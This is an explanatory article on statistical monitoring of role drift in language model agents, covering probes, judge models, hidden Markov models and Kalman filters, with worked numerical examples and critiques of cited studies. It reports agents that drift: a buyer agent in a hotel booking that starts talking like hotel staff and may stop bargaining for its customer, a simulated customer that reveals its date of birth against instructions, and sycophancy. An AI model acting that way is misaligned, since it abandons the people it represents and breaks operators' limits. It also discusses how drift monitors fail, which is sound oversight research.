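# Tracking hidden states in conversations to detect when a language model agent drifts from its role

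## What drift from a role is, and what a hidden-state model adds

Companies now use language models as agents that answer customers, write code or negotiate on someone's behalf. A developer or operator gives each agent a role, meaning its character, task and limits. Over a long conversation or task, the agent's behaviour can depart from that role, which is called drift. Some statistical methods for detecting drift treat the conversation as the visible output of a hidden state, which changes from turn to turn and cannot be observed directly. They estimate that state from what the agent writes and does.

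*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of drift in a hotel booking, where one agent acted for a human customer and another for the hotel. The hotel's agent offered late checkout for an extra $20, which brought Room 103 to $160. The customer's agent replied that it had "saved that offer for you", read back the room details and asked if there was "anything else I can assist you with today". The hotel's agent then confirmed the booking. None of this is rude or obviously false, and the customer's agent had a tool for storing offers, so it may have saved this one. But it was talking like hotel staff. It may also have stopped bargaining for the customer. If this run used the instructions printed in the paper, the agent lost a point for each dollar it spent and gained only three for late checkout.

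In other cases the drift is slower, and no single message is wrong. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) told models to play a student with ADHD who describes the school day to a friend. One focused, well-organised reply fits that role, but fourteen in a row do not.

### How a role is set

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns from its initial training text to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. An operator then narrows the role with a system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines drift as movement away from the personality that the provider specified, but many experiments test only for drift from the role set by the system prompt.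 "Role" here covers both that personality and the system prompt's instructions.

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) defines an AI agent as a system that works on its own to pursue a goal, perceiving its surroundings and acting on them. The hotel agents did this with tools for looking up prices and making bookings. A turn is one message and its reply, or one action and its result when the agent uses tools.

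At every turn the model receives the conversation again as text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, write the input for the agent's i-th reply as

s, a₁, b₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁, aᵢ

where s is the system prompt, the a's are the partner's messages and the b's are the agent's own earlier replies. In long sessions the surrounding software may replace the older part with a summary. The system prompt stays in place, but it makes up less and less of the input, and the agent's own slips become part of what it reads next. A buyer that sounded like a hotel clerk at turn 6 has an example of itself doing so at turn 7.

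### Measuring drift turn by turn

The simplest way to measure drift is to ask the same question again later. Li and colleagues let two copies of a chatbot talk for eight turns, each under its own system prompt. They then went back to each turn, replaced the partner's message with a probe question and had the agent answer it. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the instruction "Always reply in French", the probe question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the score was the probability that the reply was in French. Across 200 conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, average scores fell within the eight turns. The agent also began to follow the instruction in its partner's system prompt.

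Li and colleagues suspected that drift came from the model's attention mechanism, which spreads a fixed total of weight over all the earlier text whenever the model writes a word. In a smaller model, the share of weight on the system prompt held steady within a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Adherence to the prompt declined too, but this doesn't show that one decline caused the other. Forcing the share back up improved adherence, which gives the hypothesis some support, though it also somewhat lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test. The models are now several generations old, but the probe method is still used.

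A program can recognise French. It can't so easily recognise an anxious 40-year-old accountant, so Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, compare meanings instead. They ask the agent about its concerns, emotions or motivations before the conversation begins, and ask again after turn t. An embedding model E converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The drift score is

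driftₜ = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the later one and cos is the cosine of the angle between their vectors (their cosine similarity). Identical answers score 0, and answers whose vectors stand at right angles score 1.

The embedding score measures distance from the agent's first answer, which is not quite the same as distance from its role. An agent playing a counselling client, for example, should describe different feelings by turn 20 if the counsellor has been helpful. The score can also change little when behaviour changes a lot. Luo and Laban tested a format that labels each earlier message as the agent's own or its partner's. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, human annotators found agents adopting their partner's role in 82% of sampled conversations under the usual format and in none under the new one. The new format lowered the embedding score by 0.024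 to 0.042, depending on the probe.

Probes can also miss drift: Leins and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can keep answering direct questions in role while their spontaneous behaviour slips. The alternative is to score the conversation itself, usually with a judge, a language model that rates or classifies another model's output. Leins and colleagues used four judges on 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, the judges filled in an 18-item ADHD questionnaire about the latest stretch, without knowing the agent's role. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) had judges infer an agent's assigned personality from its dialogue. They found that how well agents kept to that personality varied with the pairing of models and the setting.

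The judge in the hotel study read each finished conversation and picked out the first message that belonged to the other role. Shekkizhar and colleagues found such role reversals in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of transaction, starting at turn 7.6 on average. They counted only conversations that ended in a completed deal, so a check on task success would have passed every one. On 150 conversations, the judge agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time, but the results still depend on which model is the judge. On the same sample, GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 flagged 46%.

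In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probe questions to measure drift in real coding sessions. They collected 57 long sessions from volunteers, copied each session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy. A typical question was about the model's favourite programming language. The default Assistant tends to disclaim such preferences, but after hours of debugging the same model might pick Python. A judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like). They measured drift as the gap between that score and the score after meaningless filler of the same length.

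On one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models showed a gap of 0.30 or more. The session came from Claude Code, so most of these models were continuing a transcript that another company's model had written. In a later extension Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 almost none, so newer models have not converged on stability. (*The Assistant Axis* (2026), which reads drift from activity inside the network, found coding conversations generally stable and drift most common in philosophy and therapy.)

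In *ContextEcho*, the shift was mostly present at the first point measured and did not grow with conversation length, unlike the decline that Li and colleagues saw. Judges from five model families disagreed about whether the average gap across all 57 sessions was positive. A separate analysis of word choice and formatting, which used no judge, did detect the shift in the main session, so it is probably not just an artefact of judging, though its size is much less certain.

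### From a series of scores to a hidden state

Each of these measurements produces a series of noisy numbers. A hidden-state model uses that series to estimate the agent's current state.

In the simplest case, the state at turn t, zₜ, has two values, "in role" and "drifted". The observation xₜ is whatever the monitor measures at that turn, such as a judge's score, an embedding, a tool call or an internal activation (the numbers a network layer produces as it processes text). The transition model, p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, uₜ), gives the probability of each state given the previous state and, in some versions, the incoming message uₜ. The observation model, p(xₜ | zₜ), gives the probability of each observation in each state.

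Filtering means updating the estimate of the present state after each observation, using only what has come in so far. Let bₜ(z) be the probability, after turn t, that the state is z. Each turn takes a prediction and then a correction:

rₜ(z) = Σ p(z | z′, uₜ) bₜ₋₁(z′)

bₜ(z) = p(xₜ | z) rₜ(z) / Σ p(xₜ | z′) rₜ(z′)

Both sums run over the possible states z′. The first line applies the transition model to the old estimate. The second gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely.

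As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent in role has a 5% chance of drifting at each turn, and a drifted agent has a 10% chance of returning. A judge flags 20% of messages from an agent in role and 60% from a drifted one. If the agent is known to start in role, the probability of drift is only 14% after one flagged message. Three more flagged messages in a row raise it to 37%, 64% and 81%. An unflagged fifth message lowers it to 59%.

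A monitor that scored each message alone could not take that run of four into account. It would also flag one in five messages from an agent that never left its role. If those errors were independent, about 89% of ten-turn conversations without drift would trigger at least one false alarm.

A running average is a stronger alternative because it also combines evidence over turns. It keeps a value mₜ = (1 − α)mₜ₋₁ + αxₜ, where α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm when mₜ crosses a fixed threshold. If the state is a single number that follows a random walk, and both its steps and the measurement error are Gaussian with constant variance, the optimal filter converges to this formula. A hidden-state model is therefore worth its extra complexity only if it includes something the average lacks, such as a role that agents leave quickly and return to slowly, or an effect of the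 incoming message.

A hidden-state model is meant to pool weak evidence over turns, give a probability instead of a score, and forecast drift. Pooling assumes that the judge's errors are independent once the state is known, and this assumption is easy to violate. In the example, tripling the odds of drift with each flag is correct only if the assumption holds. If the judge misreads one of the agent's habitual phrases, it will flag every message for the same reason, and the estimate will climb to 81% on one piece of evidence. Given how much judges disagree in the studies above, this is a practical worry.

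A probability of drift is more useful to an operator than a score of 31 on a questionnaire, because the operator can weigh it against the disruption from interrupting the agent. But its accuracy depends on the transition and observation models, and fitting those usually requires example conversations in which an annotator or judge has already marked where the drift occurred.

Forecasting uses the prediction step without the correction step. In the example, the agent has about a 25% chance of being in the drifted state five turns after the first flag. The usefulness of this forecast depends on what the operator can do with it. Leins and colleagues found no evidence that reminders triggered by measured drift worked better than reminders on a fixed schedule. Generic reminders cut the modelled rate of drift by 22% to 38%, while instructions that named the behaviours that had slipped cut it by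 87%. Their trigger was a threshold on judge scores, not a filter, so these results do not settle the value of forecasting, but they suggest that identifying which behaviours have drifted may matter more than knowing when the drift occurs.

Drift does not require a matching state inside the agent. Ding and colleagues define it only by observable responses and do not assume that any underlying "persona state" has changed. Researchers who do use a hidden state disagree about what it is. It may be a label for one of a few distinct modes that the conversation switches between. It may be a position on a continuous scale, which messages shift and which tends to return to a resting level. The account of training in Marks and colleagues suggests that the state could be the model's belief about which of its many characters is speaking. Or it may be a pattern of activations, which anyone with access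 to the network could measure directly.

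## The view that a conversation switches between hidden modes

On this view, an agent's behaviour falls into a few distinct modes, and the agent tends to stay in a mode once it enters it. Role reversals fit this view well. In the hotel example, the customer's agent started talking like hotel staff, and there is little middle ground between buying a room and selling one. Modes also tend to last because the agent rereads its own slips. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* suggests why such modes might exist. Drawing on an earlier essay, it links drift to the idea that a model talking without a human partner settles into whichever mode its training reinforced most.

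Li and colleagues measured a smooth decline over eight turns, but their curve is an average over 200 conversations and could hide abrupt switches in individual ones. In the earlier invented example, an agent has a 5% chance of leaving its role at each turn and a 10% chance of returning. Each conversation changes abruptly or not at all, yet the share of drifted agents rises smoothly from 5% at turn 1 to 24% at turn 8. Only the individual conversations could show whether agents drift gradually or switch. The coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied look more like a switch, since most of the shift had already happened by the first measurement.

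### Markov chains and hidden Markov models

A Markov chain is a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one:

p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₂, …, z₁) = p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁)

With two modes, four probabilities describe the whole chain. They form its transition matrix, which for the agent above is:

| Mode now | In role next turn | Drifted next turn |
|---|---|---|
| In role | 0.95 | 0.05 |
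| Drifted | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each row sums to 1. An agent with this matrix stays in role for 20 turns on average and then stays drifted for 10. In the long run, the share of drifted turns, π, settles where as many agents leave the role as return to it:

0.05 × (1 − π) = 0.10 × π, so π = 0.05 / 0.15 = 1/3

A third of all turns are therefore drifted, regardless of how the conversation began. The chain's switching probabilities also stay constant, so an agent in role is as likely to drift at turn 30 as at turn 3. This assumption would be wrong if agents become more likely to drift as a conversation gets longer.

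In a hidden Markov model, such as the drift model described earlier, the chain itself is unseen. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, set out the standard assumption that each observation depends only on the state at that turn:

p(xₜ | z₁, …, zₜ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | zₜ)

### Filtering four messages

Suppose that the judge now raises fewer false alarms than in the earlier example, flagging 10% of turns from an agent in role and still 60% of turns from a drifted one. Before the first message, the probability of drift is 0.05. With only two modes, the filtering recursion reduces to a few short formulas. If b is the probability of drift after the last turn, the probability before the next observation is

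r = 0.90 b + 0.05 (1 − b)

and the judge's verdict then changes it to

after a flag: 0.60 r / [0.60 r + 0.10 (1 − r)]

after no flag: 0.40 r / [0.40 r + 0.90 (1 − r)]

For the sequence flag, flag, no flag, flag, the arithmetic is:

| Turn | Judge | Probability of drift before the verdict | Probability of drift after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | 0.05 | 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.095) = 0.24 |
| 2 | Flag | 0.90 × 0.24 + 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.25 | 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.075) = 0.67 |
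| 3 | No flag | 0.90 × 0.67 + 0.05 × 0.33 = 0.62 | 0.248 / (0.248 + 0.341) = 0.42 |
| 4 | Flag | 0.90 × 0.42 + 0.05 × 0.58 = 0.41 | 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.059) = 0.81 |

The probability of drift after the third message, which the judge did not flag, depends on the earlier messages. It would be 2% if this message had come first, but it is 42% after two flagged messages, because a drifted mode usually lasts and the judge misses 40% of drifted turns.

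Without further verdicts, the gap between the probability and one third shrinks by 15% each turn. The forecast for five turns after the last flag in the table is 54%.

### Learning the modes from transcripts

The example took its probabilities as given. An analyst can estimate them by counting if the drifted turns in the transcripts are already marked. If they aren't, the standard method is expectation-maximisation, which is called the Baum-Welch algorithm when applied to these models.

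The expectation-maximization algorithm starts from a guess at the transition probabilities and flag rates. The expectation step uses that guess to calculate the probability of each mode at each turn given the whole transcript, including later messages. This takes a forward pass, which is the filter, and a backward pass. In the example, the later messages raise the probability of drift from 24% to 67% at turn 1 and from 42% to 76% at turn 3.

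The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractional counts, so a turn that is 76% likely to be drifted counts as 0.76 of a drifted turn. The new flag rate for the drifted mode is the fractional count of flagged drifted turns divided by that of all drifted turns. The transition probabilities come from fractional counts of pairs of neighbouring turns. The two steps alternate until the fit stops improving. Because the result can depend on the first guess, analysts usually try several.

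The algorithm does not name the modes it returns. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) points out that swapping "mode 1" and "mode 2" leaves the fit unchanged, so comparisons between groups have to rely on the observations each mode tends to produce. An analyst who calls the mode with more flags "drifted" is interpreting the result. In that mode, the agent might instead be writing long technical messages that confuse the judge.

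The analyst must also choose the number of modes. More modes always allow a closer fit, so the usual criteria subtract a penalty for each extra parameter. With L the maximised likelihood, p the number of parameters and T the number of observations, they are

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log T

and the analyst picks the model with the lowest value. A model with K modes and a yes-or-no flag has K² free parameters if the starting probabilities follow from the transition matrix, so a third mode adds five. With 1,000 turns, that mode has to raise log L by more than 5 to win under AIC, and by more than 17 under BIC.

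Both criteria can pick too many modes. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) reports a simulation with three true states in which AIC chose four in 84 of 100 trials, while BIC chose three every time. When the data contained outliers, BIC chose four in all 100. Pohle and colleagues explain that the extra states "mop up" structure that the model left out, such as outliers or differences between individuals. In conversations, a few users who paste in very long documents might be enough to create a third "mode".

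### Persistence in labelled conversations

Some evidence that behaviour persists comes from a simpler model with no hidden states. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied three behaviours: hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (undue deference to the user). None of these is necessarily drift, although an agent that stops refusing may have gone beyond the limits of its role.

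The researchers used one open model from each of three families: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model on each of six datasets, using existing questions. Each conversation opened with a sample answer, and consecutive questions were similar in topic. A program labelled the behaviour as present or absent at each turn by matching phrases or correct answers. The researchers then counted how often each label followed the other, which gave them a two-state Markov chain. The chain's states are the labels themselves, and the researchers did not estimate an unseen mode or use a filter or expectation-maximisation.

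Their measure of persistence was the trace of the transition matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. Let a be the probability that the behaviour is present after a turn where it was present, and c the probability that it is absent after a turn where it was absent. The trace is a + c. If the last turn makes no difference, the behaviour is equally likely after either label:

a = 1 − c, so a + c = 1

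A trace above 1 means that a is greater than 1 − c, so the behaviour is more likely after itself than after its absence. The trace minus 1 equals the difference between these probabilities, a − (1 − c). It is also the matrix's second eigenvalue, λ₂, because the eigenvalues sum to the trace and one of them is always 1. The influence of the present turn shrinks as λ₂ᵏ over k turns.

The mean trace across the six datasets was 1.31. Refusal persisted most, with traces of 1.57 and 1.59 on its two datasets. On one of these, SORRY-Bench, a refusal followed 90% of refusals but only 33% of other answers. Hallucination persisted much less, with traces of 1.12 and 1.13, and sycophancy ranged from 1.14 to 1.33. Behaviour two and three turns back still had a small effect, so these are not exactly Markov chains. If they were, the influence of a refusal would fall to about 6% of its original size after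 five turns, and that of a hallucination to less than 2% after two. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, tested only on hallucination and sycophancy, had traces from 0.99 to 1.40.

In the open models, Simhi and colleagues also averaged the activations at the first word of the answer, separately for turns with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and only 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 pairs of model and dataset, angle and trace had a rank correlation of 0.78. When behaviour switched from one turn to the next, the activations rotated on average only 77% of the way from one average to the other. The researchers call this a "geometric trap", but acknowledge that a correlation doesn't show causation. The 18 pairs also cluster by behaviour, so they are not 18 independent confirmations.

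Shuffling the questions weakens the case for a trap. The angles hardly changed, but the mean trace fell to 1.06. The researchers conclude that a change of topic dissolves the influence of earlier turns. There is a duller explanation: similar questions tend to get similar answers, so a run of refusals may just reflect a run of questions about weapons. (Pooling easy and hard conversations can raise the trace in the same way.)

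They ran a partial check on Llama, comparing answers to the same question after different earlier behaviour. The two repeat rates add up to 1.17 and 1.05 for the refusal datasets, and to between 1.03 and 1.20 across all six datasets. The previous turn therefore still has some influence, but for refusal it is far smaller than the main figures suggest. The exact size is uncertain because the check used one model and a pool of 200 questions per dataset.

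Labelling errors also matter, because random errors make a chain look less persistent than it is. In a hand check of 900 examples, the program had mislabelled 6.5%. With a noisy judge, the effect is large. The hidden chain in the worked example has a trace of 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85. If a researcher treated the judge's flags as the states, a flagged turn would follow 44% of flagged turns and an unflagged turn would follow 80% of unflagged ones, for a trace of only 1.24. A hidden Markov model can correct for this if its assumptions about the judge are right.

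### A hidden state behind right and wrong answers

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, fitted a model whose states really are hidden. They wanted to know how far to trust an estimate of a language model's reliability if its errors come in clusters. They observed whether each answer was correct and which benchmark the question came from. The hidden "interaction state" followed a Markov chain and set the chance of success on each type of question.

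The researchers built the sessions from benchmark questions, not from real users' conversations. They put the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 one after another, keeping the full history in one conversation for reasoning and another for coding. To choose the number of states, they fitted each candidate model to the first 70% of a session and scored it by the log probability it assigned to the remaining results. A model with one state treats the answers as independent, so it serves as the baseline.

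| Session | One state | Two states | Three states | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.427 | −72.228 | −72.215 | −72.212 |
| Claude, coding | −21.539 | −23.120 | −23.047 | −22.950 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.203 | −70.374 | −70.379 | −70.369 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.633 | −25.404 | −25.363 | −25.341 |

Higher scores are better. The one-state model scored best in two of the four sessions. In Claude's reasoning session, the three-state model scored 0.21 higher than the one-state model, making the whole held-out stretch about 24% more probable, which is very little evidence for hidden modes.

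The states fitted to that session nevertheless look convincing. Claude's success rates in the three states were 95%, 66% and 16%, and each state had at least a 93% chance of continuing to the next question. A spell in the worst state would last 16 questions on average. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call the states statistical constructs, not internal states of the model, though the pattern could easily be read as Claude losing its way and recovering.

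Allowing for hidden states made the reliability estimate for Claude's reasoning less certain. The estimate had a mean of 89% and a 95% interval 22 percentage points wide, much wider than under a model of independent answers. The researchers conclude that assuming independence may make reliability claims overconfident, but their own checks make it doubtful that clustered errors caused the difference here. Shuffling the results should have removed any clustering and narrowed the interval, yet the interval grew slightly, to 23 points. On artificial data with no dependence, the three-state model still gave an interval of 15 points, against 3 for the independent model, and its estimate was less accurate. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from fitting three states.

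The method does work on data with lasting modes. On artificial data from a chain with a 90% chance of staying in the same state, the hidden Markov model beat the independent model by about 21 on the held-out score and estimated reliability more accurately. By comparison, the gain on Claude's session was only 0.21. Long runs of unrelated benchmark questions may not produce lasting modes, or one session may be too short to reveal them.

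### Modes that engineers build in

Some designers give an agent modes on purpose. In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) built a virtual patient for training medical staff to calm difficult conversations. Its personality has two dimensions, dominance and warmth, each with five levels, which makes 25 possible personalities. Each level is a short block of instructions, and the software inserts the blocks for the current dominance and warmth levels into the system prompt.

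After each message from the user, a language model scores the user's dominance and warmth, and the software draws the patient's next level at random. The probabilities are a weighted sum, with half the weight on levels near the present one, a tenth on levels near the patient's default, a tenth on the user's estimated state and three tenths on the previous probabilities. In a trial with 40 people, the patient started out hostile and became warmer as users treated it kindly.

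*Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write a finite-state machine for a fictional character. The model read the character's profile, listed the character's main states and wrote code for moving between them. After each event in the story, the code updated the state, which then guided the character's next action. On a benchmark of 83 characters and 5,141 scenes, the method scored 83.7 out of 100 for agreement with what the characters actually did. Resetting the state before every update lowered the score to 82.6, so remembering the state helped slightly.

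A second version by Peng and colleagues keeps a probability for every state, and the event changes the transition probabilities. Mathematically, this is the prediction step of a filter without the correction step. It predicts which state the character should be in next but never checks that prediction against the character's replies. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) partly addresses this by letting the agent's written reflections adjust the transition probabilities of its "behavior-inertia" model.

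The virtual patient's software stores a state and uses it to produce behaviour, whereas a monitor uses behaviour to infer a state that nobody has stored. The patient's shift from hostile to warm is not evidence that language models have natural modes, because its designers wrote the rule that made it shift.

An imposed state does not prevent drift either. A patient instructed to be hostile may still answer politely, as language models tend to. The stored state is part of the role, so a separate monitor would have to check whether the agent is following it. The machine's inputs can also be poor. On 109 test messages, the model that scored users in the trial came within one point of the experts' dominance rating at most 33% of the time, although it reached 73% for warmth.

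### Whether two modes are enough

The analyst chooses the labels "in role" and "drifted", and they may be too coarse. An agent playing a tough negotiator could turn friendly, forget its budget or start speaking for the other side, and each of these needs a different response.

An analyst can at least test the number of modes by fitting models with one, two, three or more and seeing which best predicts new conversations. The reliability study did this. Its most useful result may be that the one-state model predicted best in two sessions, which shows that the method can reject hidden modes altogether.

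Better evidence for several modes comes from text that models write while reasoning. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at the end of each sentence and fitted a switching model, in which each hidden mode has its own rule for how the activations change. In models trained for reasoning, the effective number of modes was about five or six, and the mode stayed the same from one sentence to the next roughly 80% of the time. Prediction improved as the number of modes rose from one to a few, then levelled off. The switching model predicted better than a single linear rule, but worse when the sentences were shuffled, so the modes do depend on order.

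However, these modes seem to be stages of solving a problem, and Harrasse and colleagues don't claim that the same structure appears in agents or long-horizon planning. A model that moves through a calculation in stages doesn't necessarily leave a role in the same way.

Whether the labels must correspond to real states depends on what the model is for. Pohle and colleagues distinguish forecasting, classification and learning about the process that produced the data. A monitor that classifies turns can openly use the analyst's definition of drift, and the test is whether its labels match that definition in transcripts that people have marked. For forecasting, the states need not be real. Pohle and colleagues give the example of share prices, where forecasts can be good even if nobody believes that the market has a fixed number of states.

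Claims about what the modes are need much stronger evidence, because a model can predict well and still have the wrong modes. In *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the error in locating the modes, given the error in fitting the observations. The bound applies to observations with Gaussian noise, such as continuous scores. Halving the distance between similar modes makes it 4 times as large when there are two of them and 64 times as large when there are four.

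Halving the bound takes about 4 times as many conversations when the number of fitted modes is right, and about 16 times as many when it is too high. With too many modes, several fitted modes may represent a single real mode, and Pham and colleagues show that the data may not determine their separate transition probabilities. The fitted probability of returning to the role could therefore be meaningless even if the monitor's forecasts are accurate.

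The more serious difficulty is that drift might be gradual, with no distinct modes. A chain can approximate gradual drift if it has enough ordered states and moves mostly between neighbouring ones. The virtual patient's five levels of warmth are already close to this. If modes fitted to real conversations showed the same pattern, they would mostly just divide a continuous scale into steps, and a single continuous quantity would describe the same behaviour with fewer parameters.

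## The view that drift is movement around a resting level

On this view, drift is a matter of degree. Parts of the context, such as a user's conflicting requests or the agent's own earlier slips, push the agent away from its role, while others, such as the system prompt or a reminder of the goal, pull it back. Drift stops growing at the level where these influences balance. An analyst can estimate this resting level and look for ways to lower it.

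The alternative view is that drift accumulates, with every turn adding a little and nothing removing it. A resting level would be better for long conversations, because turn 200 need not be worse than turn 20. But the resting level itself can be bad, as with an agent that ignores half its instructions at every turn.

### A linear state-space model

The usual mathematics for this view is a linear state-space model. The hidden state is a number instead of a mode, and both the transition model and the observation model are linear with Gaussian noise:

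zₜ = z* + φ(zₜ₋₁ − z*) + wₜ

xₜ = zₜ + vₜ

Here z* is the resting level, wₜ is a random push and vₜ is measurement error. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) points out that such noise terms stand for whatever the model leaves out and don't mean that language is random.

The persistence φ is the share of a departure from z* that remains one turn later. With φ = 0.8, about half of a departure is gone after three turns. With φ = 1, the state is a random walk and has no resting level. With φ = 0, the state varies around z* independently of earlier turns. If φ is negative, the state overshoots z*. If φ is above 1 or below −1, departures grow.

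The Kalman filter estimates the state, and *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as the exact Bayesian update for linear-Gaussian models. It predicts and then corrects, like the filter for modes:

rₜ = z* + φ(mₜ₋₁ − z*)

mₜ = rₜ + Kₜ(xₜ − rₜ)

The estimate after turn t is mₜ, and the prediction before the new observation is rₜ. The gain Kₜ is V / (V + R), where V is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement error. The gain is therefore small when the judge is noisy.

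Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge scores drift from 0 to 100, the resting level is 20 and φ is 0.8. The standard deviation is 3 for the random pushes and 6 for the judge's errors, so the gain settles at 0.31. If the estimate is 20 and the judge then gives two scores of 50, the estimate rises to 29 and then 34. The forecast for five turns later is 25. A running average with the same weight would reach 36 and forecast 36 for every later turn, because it has no resting level.

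### Divergence from GPT-4.1

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a finite level. They measured it against a reference model, GPT-4.1, which received the original goal and read the same conversation as the model under test. Let qₜ(y) be the probability that the tested model gives to a continuation y at turn t, and let pₜ(y) be GPT-4.1's probability for it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

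Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) log [qₜ(y) / pₜ(y)]

It is 0 if the two models agree exactly, and large if the tested model favours words that GPT-4.1 would rarely use. The researchers describe its course with the recurrence

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is the systematic change at the present level of divergence, ηₜ is noise no larger than ε, and δₜ is the effect of a corrective step such as a reminder. The resting level D* is the value at which the expected change is zero.

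One experiment had models rewrite a passage for eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within 100 to 200 words. Each later turn brought a request that conflicted with those rules, such as "Add a personal anecdote." In a printed example with a limit of 130 words, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept to the limit at first, then wrote 170 and 160 words, and returned to 125 after a reminder. The running average of divergence levelled off at about 0.7 for GPT-4.1 itself, 15.0 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and 17.5 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. (A running average over all turns tends to flatten anyway, because each new turn counts for less.)

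The other experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a shop or airline customer and talks to a service agent. The experiment tested the model playing the customer. One customer revealed its date of birth despite instructions not to. In the reminder condition, the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. A judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's profile, goal and conversation.

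| Customer model | KL, no reminders | KL, reminders | Judge, no reminders | Judge, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Without reminders, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from early to late turns. Reminders lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the judge's scores by 16% to 27%. Similarity in meaning to GPT-4.1's replies changed little, and fell slightly for two of the three models. The resting level was also poor, since without reminders every model's average score from the judge was below 3, the score for a partially aligned reply.

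The size of the reminder effect is uncertain because another table in the paper gives different figures for what seems to be the same comparison. In that table, LLaMA-3.1-8B has a divergence of 0.42 without reminders and 0.29 with them, and judge scores of 4.1 and 4.6.

### What the regression can show

To test for a pull towards the resting level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

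Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

They read a negative slope b as a restoring force and took −a/b as the resting level. Moving Dₜ to the right-hand side gives

Dₜ₊₁ = a + (1 + b)Dₜ + noise

so the persistence φ is 1 + b. A slope of −0.2 would mean a gradual return. A slope of −1 means no memory at all. The fitted levels are close to the averages from the rewriting task, so the fits presumably come from there.

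| Model | Condition | Slope b | Persistence 1 + b | R² | Resting level −a/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Baseline | −0.957 | 0.04 | 0.494 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.626 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Baseline | −1.049 | −0.05 | 0.494 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Reminders | −1.007 | −0.01 | 0.278 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Baseline | −1.432 | −0.43 | 0.723 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reminders | −2.444 | −1.44 | 0.538 | 17.6 |

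Pure noise also gives a slope of −1. Suppose that each turn's divergence is an independent draw with variance σ². An unusually high value will usually precede a lower one, simply because most values are lower. The change then has variance 2σ² and a covariance of −σ² with Dₜ, so

b = −σ² / σ² = −1

R² = (−σ²)² / (σ² × 2σ²) = 0.5

The baseline fits for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B have slopes of −0.957 and −1.049, both with an R² of 0.494. These values are very close to what pure noise would produce. A series of pure noise has a stable average, but nothing pulls it back there, because a departure in one turn does not carry over to the next.

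The other slopes don't strengthen the argument. Each fit seems to use only seven turn-to-turn changes, since the paper's rank correlations are all values that are possible with seven points but not with eight. If so, none of the six slopes is more than 1.5 standard errors from −1. The researchers report that b stayed negative when they resampled conversations, but a negative slope is weak evidence because even a random walk gives one on average in a series this short.

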